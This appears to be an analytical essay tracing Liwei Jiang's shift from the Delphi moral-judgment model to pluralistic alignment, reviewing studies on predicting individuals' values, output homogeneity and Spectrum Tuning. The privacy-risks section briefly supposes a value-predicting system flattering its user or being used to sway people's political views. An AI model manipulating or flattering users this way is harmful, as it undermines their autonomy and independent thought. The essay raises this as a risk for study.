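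In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on 480 people from 12 countries. They made the task harder by hiding every answer in one area, such as religion, and asking the model to infer them from the other areas. Gemini got 52.1% right when it received the remaining answers as a list of statements in the IndieValueCatalog format, and 57.4% when other prompts had first summarized them into a written profile, so part of the difficulty lies in how the information is presented. Removing demographics from the profile reduced the score to 54.8%, which suggests that demographics still help when a model has no direct evidence about an area. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right range, so their percentages are not comparable with Jiang's.

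Interviews have given better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an earlier project in which models predicted people's answers to the US General Social Survey with a normalized accuracy of 0.83 from interviews and 0.74 from demographics. Normalized accuracy adjusts for how consistently people repeat their own answers. In another project the paper describes, raw accuracy was about 0.72 and normalized accuracy was 0.88, which implies that people repeated their earlier answers about 82% of the time (0.72 / 0.88). On that evidence, a perfect score on a test like Jiang's is unattainable, and 74.7% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

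*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found almost no benefit from adding detailed personal data to demographics. Models with a rich record of each person scored 0.748 on new tasks and models with only demographics scored 0.746, compared with 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that many models had a low average error on personality questionnaires because they stayed close to typical scores, just as the majority answer in Jiang's table does well without using any information about the individual.

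One explanation for the disagreement is that personal information helps most when the new question resembles those the person has already answered. Better ways of grouping people may also recover some of what demographics miss. In Sorensen's 2025 dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, clusters based on people's judgments were far more predictive than the same number of demographic groups. This supports Jiang's criticism of demographics, but also suggests that grouping people is less of a problem when they are grouped by what they think.

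### Artificial Hivemind

To represent different people, a model must be able to give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models vary their answers to open-ended requests, such as those for slogans, metaphors and product descriptions, rather than specifically to moral questions. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

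The team filtered real conversations with chatbots to make Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 requests that have no single right answer. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured how alike the answers were by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1.

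In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, even though they come from different companies. This matters for pluralism because a user who consults several models expecting independent opinions may get much the same one from each.

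Jiang and colleagues also studied the automatic raters that developers use to train and evaluate models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from language models, from reward models (which predict how highly people would rate an answer) and from models prompted to act as judges. The automatic scores matched the average human rating less closely where people disagreed or where answers were of similar quality. If people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one much higher, training on those scores will make the model stop producing the other.

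Some of that drop would happen even if the raters were no worse on these items. When answers have nearly equal human ratings, small errors can change their order, which lowers the correlation. An average of 25 ratings is also less certain where people disagree. The comparison uses that average as its standard, although Jiang had argued in 2023 that averages hide disagreement. The comparison therefore shows that the raters are less reliable on contested answers, but not whether they favor one group of people over another.

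### How strong the evidence for homogeneity is

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' paper. Jiang's team had asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer's team collected answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that 90.2% of the answers used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The rest used many rarer metaphors, such as time as a thief. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers still showed little diversity.

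Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Jiang and colleagues had compared the scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic. When Schaeffer's team compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all the same-request pairs in one of the original tests. An effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested. Neither team has a reliable sample of human answers, and people might well choose a river too when asked for a metaphor about time.

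Jiang and colleagues had also concluded that developers need to change how they train models, after finding that a different way of sampling words did little to make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the request can increase variety without new training. Telling 15 newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés made their answers more varied by several measures, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

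### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* includes an experiment showing that different training helps, which *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. Sorensen and colleagues gathered more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, choosing tasks whose answers vary. Many consist of one person's answers to a series of questions, and others are collections of poems or random draws from a set of numbers.

Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by several question-and-answer pairs in random order. The model predicts each answer in turn, and training adjusts it only on the answers. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. In the opening example, a model that says "wrong" with probability q has an average penalty of

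−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when q = 0.6. A model that put 99% on "wrong" would have an average penalty of about 1.85, even though "wrong" is the majority view. A model with no information about the person therefore gets the lowest penalty by matching the spread of opinion. Once it has some of that person's answers, it does best by shifting its probabilities towards them. This connects two of the three targets, the population's distribution of opinion and the individual's values.

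The team applied Spectrum Tuning to the pretrained versions of the same Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as in their steerability tests. Using data sources they had not used in training, they compared the resulting models with the pretrained versions and with the developers' instruction-tuned versions, the kind people usually chat with. On seven tests of matching a distribution, the models with Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained ones in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. On an international opinion survey, Gemma's Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers (the square of the distance used in the earlier table) was 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.094 in the pretrained version and 0.270 in the instruction-tuned one.

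The gains in predicting individuals were smaller. On World Values Survey answers, the models trained with Spectrum Tuning were right 41.7% to 44.3% of the time, and the instruction-tuned ones 39.4% to 40.6%. (The set-up differed from IndieValueCatalog's and used at most 21 earlier answers.) Spectrum Tuning did more to match the models' confidence to their accuracy. The gap between the two averaged 0.6 points for Gemma after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 22.3 points in the instruction-tuned version. This is useful for an assistant, which could ask for a user's opinion when its confidence is low instead of assuming one.

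The training also increased variety. Given tasks with many valid answers, Gemma produced about 40 distinct valid ones on average in 100 attempts, compared with 6 for the instruction-tuned version. But the team's models often missed specific requirements, such as answering in five words, and generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests with one right answer. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the two goals may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models for them. The results so far show that training can restore much of the variety in fairly small models, but makes them somewhat less useful.

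### The risks of fitting AI to one person

Jiang and colleagues warn that individualistic alignment requires private information about what people believe, and that users may disclose even more to a system that seems to share their values. Leaving out demographics does not fully protect users' privacy. When Wang and colleagues removed demographics from respondents' profiles, Gemini could still identify the country of every German respondent, although it rarely guessed Indian respondents' education correctly.

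A system could also draw the wrong conclusions about someone, for example by giving too much weight to one statement or ignoring evidence against its first impression. If its conclusions are correct, whoever controls it could use them to influence the person's political views or behavior. Jiang and colleagues warn that systems fitted this closely to a person could reduce people's autonomy and weaken independent thought.

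They propose that developers be open about how they use personal data and obtain informed consent, that researchers look for these biases while designing their methods, and that safeguards ensure systems empower users rather than manipulate them. The consent requirement is concrete, but the safeguard against manipulation is only an aim because they don't specify who would enforce it or how users could inspect and correct their profiles.

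They also recognize that predicting someone's values doesn't settle how a system should act on them, especially since people's preferences change over time and with context. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a user is one of the 40 people who call the act fine. It could agree with the user or explain why 60 others think the act is wrong. Both responses use the same prediction, so a test of predictive accuracy cannot distinguish a system that supports independent thought from one that flatters its user.

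## What Jiang's own statements changed and what they kept

A paper with a dozen authors is weak evidence of what any one of them believes. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. Jiang's website gives the order of authors for each paper.

| Date | Text | Jiang's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, 2022, 2025 | Three versions of the Delphi paper | Led all three |
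| 2023 | *Value Kaleidoscope* | Second of 13 authors; Taylor Sorensen led |
| December 2023 | Talk with Zeerak Talat | Gave her half alone |
| 2024 | *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* | Eighth of 12; Sorensen led |
| 2024 | *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* | Led; first of 4 |
| 2025 | *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* | Fifth of 12; Jillian Fisher led |
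| 2025 | *Artificial Hivemind* | Led; first of 10 |
| 2025 | *Spectrum Tuning* | Seventh of 8; Sorensen led |
| 2025–2026 | Research statement and seminar abstracts | Wrote alone |

Sorensen led the papers that define pluralism. After Delphi, Jiang led the work on individuals and on how similar models' answers are. Yejin Choi, who supervised both of them, is last author on every joint paper in the table, so a change of direction in the papers could reflect the group's views as much as Jiang's. Statements Jiang made alone are better evidence of her own view, but there are far fewer of them.

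### Cultures in 2021, distributions in 2022

In the first version of the *Delphi* paper, which appeared on 14 October 2021, Jiang and her co-authors called a universal set of moral precepts "neither reasonable nor tenable". Their open questions included how a machine could tell widely accepted norms from personal preferences, and how it could take account of different cultures. Talat and colleagues did not publish their critique until 7 November, so these concerns can't have been a response to it.

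Jiang made a similar point in an interview for GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, which appeared after the demo had been open for a few weeks. "We're starting to think about multiculturalism in Delphi," she said, because something may offend people in one culture and not in another. She also said the team was not sure they could call what Delphi was doing reasoning. In Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, she described Delphi as a "commonsense moral model" for complicated everyday situations. Neither interview explains her later turn to pluralism, since both were about a system she had only just released.

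A multicultural Delphi would still have fallen well short of the later work, because it could give each country its own verdict without representing the people there who disagreed. Representing cultures this way requires more data and a place name in the question, but it doesn't require changing the format of one answer per situation.

In the revised Delphi paper of July 2022, Jiang and her co-authors went further and asked whether a machine could give "distributional moral opinions", whether developers could customise it to particular value systems, and whether one system could hold conflicting values together. Later projects took up all three questions. *Spectrum Tuning* dealt with distributions, the study of individual values dealt with customisation, and Kaleido dealt with conflicting values.

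The question about distributions was not in the 2021 version. By July 2022 the team had read Talat and colleagues' critique and was responding to it in the same revision that added the question. The criticism may therefore have prompted the question, though the paper doesn't confirm this. A list of open questions doesn't commit anyone to working on them, and this one matters more than most only because members of the team went on to do so.

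### Sharing a stage with a critic

On 7 December 2023, Jiang and Talat each spoke about the dispute over Delphi and how it had shaped their research, then held a joint discussion. Jiang titled her talk "Delphi, and My Sparked Research Journey". She began with Delphi, then asked how far the field had come in two years towards AI that is ethically informed, socially aware and culturally inclusive.

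She answered with a map of seven later projects. Several dealt with defeasible judgments, which further facts can overturn. ClarifyDelphi, led by Valentina Pyatkin, generates a clarifying question about a situation. Jiang and Kavel Rao led another project to find circumstances that make an action more or less acceptable. For example, setting a fire is fine in a campsite's fire pit but not in a dry forest.

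These projects make a single verdict more sensitive to context. Kaleido, also on the map, deals with cases that more facts may not settle, because honesty and kindness can conflict even when everyone knows exactly what happened. Jiang gave Kaleido far more slides than any other follow-up project, but she presented it as one of Delphi's descendants rather than as a correction.

Talat's half was mostly about how the critique came to be written. A friend mentioned Delphi at about 3am on 16 October 2021, and Talat was tweeting about it within the hour. Talat and the other critics tried not to be too harsh and considered dropping the response whenever the online argument went quiet. Talat listed "a lot of hurt feelings" among the outcomes and wrote that science and conflict go hand in hand. A later slide cites *Value Kaleidoscope* without comment.

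The slide for the joint discussion contains only the question "How did we resolve our conflicts?" The slides therefore show that the two could discuss their dispute in public, but not how much they had come to agree about machine morality.

The Kaleido paper, which Jiang co-wrote, offers firmer evidence that the criticism had an effect. It cites Talat and colleagues among the works on how majority votes hide variation in people's opinions. At least one part of the criticism of Delphi had become a starting point for the group's next project.

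### The 2025 article

Ten days after the talk, *Nature Machine Intelligence* received a new version of the Delphi paper, which it published in January 2025. The title had changed twice by then, from *Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and then to *Investigating machine moral judgement*, the most modest of the three. In the new abstract, Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a system trained to predict the judgments of US participants. The methods section keeps the older wording, in which Delphi's yes/no answers are meant to show whether "general society" agrees with a statement.

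In the discussion, Jiang and colleagues responded to the argument that morality is too personal to teach to a machine. They accepted that people have deep moral disagreements, but cited research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that found important similarities between people's moral systems. They concluded that "it may be possible to teach moral universals to AI systems". They then called morality "neither monolithic nor static", and said that AI should be sensitive to differences between societies, to changes over time and to pluralism.

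These two passages are compatible. Nearly everyone may condemn killing a stranger for fun while disagreeing about mercy killing, and an AI system would need to handle both kinds of case and distinguish between them. A single verdict from Delphi does not show whether people broadly agree on the case. The 2021 version had already listed distinguishing shared norms from personal preferences as an open problem, and the 2025 article does not solve it.

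The 2025 article is more hopeful about universals than the 2021 version, the opposite of what we would expect if Jiang had simply retreated from shared morality. They differ partly because the passages discuss different things. A complete moral code for everyone is a much stronger idea than a few points of wide agreement, so Jiang could consistently reject the code and hope to teach the points of agreement.

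### Delphi Hybrid

The same article describes Delphi Hybrid, which combines Delphi's predictions with explicit moral rules to catch errors such as approving of genocide that creates jobs. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the situation into parts, and GPT-3 rewords it. "Shooting a bear to save your child" yields "shooting a bear", "save your child" and rewordings such as "defending your child by shooting a bear".
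2. Delphi labels the situation, its parts and the rewordings as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1).
3. Hand-written rules add labels of their own, based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". To decide how a rule applies, the program uses COMET, a model that predicts an event's likely causes and effects, and counts the morally important terms in its predictions.
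4. The program links each pair of labels that breaks a logical constraint, for example because the two contradict each other.

The labels and links form a graph. To get a single verdict from it, the program decides which labels to keep by maximising

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps label i and 0 if it drops it. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's labels of the whole situation and its rewordings, and 1 for all other labels. Each linked pair has a variable xᵢⱼ, which can be 1 unless the program keeps both labels. Keeping a label adds its weight to the score but subtracts one point for every kept label it conflicts with. A label from a rule is worth dropping if it conflicts with at least two kept labels, while Delphi's label for the whole situation is worth dropping only if it conflicts with at least four. A majority vote among the remaining labels gives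 the verdict.

Delphi itself labels "mass genocide for greater good" as "neutral". But it labels "mass genocide" and two rewordings of the full situation as "bad", and applying the rules on killing and impartiality also gives "bad". The program identifies the labels that don't fit and gives a final verdict of "bad".

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The team took the difficult queries from the public demo and asked five annotators to judge each one. When the annotators disagreed, the majority's label still counted as the right answer.

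In her research statement, Jiang presents Delphi Hybrid as completing the top-down half of Rawls's framework. Delphi Hybrid does add principles, but it can only overrule them in particular cases. Rawls's reflective equilibrium would also let people rewrite the principles themselves, which Delphi Hybrid has no way to do.

Delphi Hybrid and Kaleido also treat conflict differently, although the team was working on both in 2023. Delphi Hybrid treats contradictions between labels as mistakes and removes as many as it can. Kaleido lists both sides of a conflict without treating either as an error.

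Jiang and colleagues say that the graph itself can be the output "if a single judgement is not required", and that people could change the rules to fit their own moral preferences. Someone reading the full graph for the bear example could see a negative label for shooting the bear beside a positive one for saving the child, much as they might in one of Kaleido's lists. But all the accuracy results are for the version that returns one verdict.

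### The research statement and the 2026 talks

By May 2025, Jiang was listing pluralistic alignment first among the current topics on her CV, ahead of secure language models and long-term risks. Her research statement for the 2025–26 academic job market includes a section on building the foundation of alignment. There she describes Delphi as a model of "commonly shared human morality" and then turns to plural values and cultures. She writes that as AI systems spread around the world, it is vital to build AI that "moves beyond shared morality".

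That sentence is the closest she comes to explaining the change, and the reason she gives is AI's global reach rather than a fault in Delphi. Her reason is a reasonable one, because a research demo that reflects American crowdworkers' views can carry a warning label, while a chatbot used in more than 110 countries will have many users who don't share the views it expresses by default. But a system used in only one town would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because people there would also disagree with each other.

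The statement describes Delphi less carefully than the journal article does. Jiang repeats the uneven accuracy comparison with GPT-3 and says that Delphi models "human moral judgment", without adding that the judgments came mainly from people in the United States. She also writes "I developed Delphi" but credits Kaleido to "my colleagues and I".

Most of the statement is about other research, some of which still relies on a single standard. WildGuard, for example, detects harmful requests and responses, and HieraSuite trains models to put a system's instructions above a user's when they conflict. PluralisticBehaviorSuite tests whether models keep to custom rules during long conversations. Here "pluralistic" means that different deployments have different rules, which may not reflect their users' values.

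In 2026 Jiang gave seminars with the same title as the research statement, including one at the University of Illinois on 2 April. In her abstracts, she describes values as contextual, conflicting and culturally diverse. In the abstract for a talk at UMass, she asks how AI can align with human morality while people still struggle with its "complexity, contradictions, and evolution". In January 2026 she received a grant of 100,000 hours of computing time for research on pluralistic alignment, and that July she co-organized a workshop on the subject.

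### A change of mind or a wider programme

One reading is that Jiang changed her mind. In 2024 she set out to predict the personal idiosyncrasies that she and her co-authors had wanted to abstract away in 2022. In the 2023 talk she criticized AI systems for washing out variation, a criticism that fits Delphi well. The Kaleido paper's citation of Talat and colleagues suggests that their work partly prompted the change, and "moves beyond shared morality" sounds as if she had found the earlier goal insufficient.

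On the other reading, she widened a single programme of research. She and her co-authors rejected universal precepts and raised cultural differences before the critique appeared. They wrote down the later research questions in 2022, while defending Delphi. Seven people, including Jiang and Sorensen, co-wrote both the Kaleido paper and the 2025 Delphi article, which went to the journal after Kaleido was finished. It would be odd for them to submit a long defence of an approach they had just given up.

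Jiang's job application and her talk about her "research journey" deserve less weight than they first seem to, because both gave her a reason to make years of research look like one plan. The texts from 2021 and 2022 are more reliable evidence of continuity because she could not have known what she would work on next. They support continuity in her attention to culture better than in her attention to disagreement within a population, which first appears after the critique.

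The clearest sign of a change of mind would be Jiang giving up something she had earlier defended, and the best candidate is the use of average or majority opinion as a standard. She objected to averaging in December 2023, but the article she submitted that month uses majority votes to grade Delphi Hybrid's answers. Jiang and colleagues justify this by saying that accuracy shows which model best reflects "average human judgement", especially in morally ambiguous cases, but according to her talk, an average hides the most in those cases.
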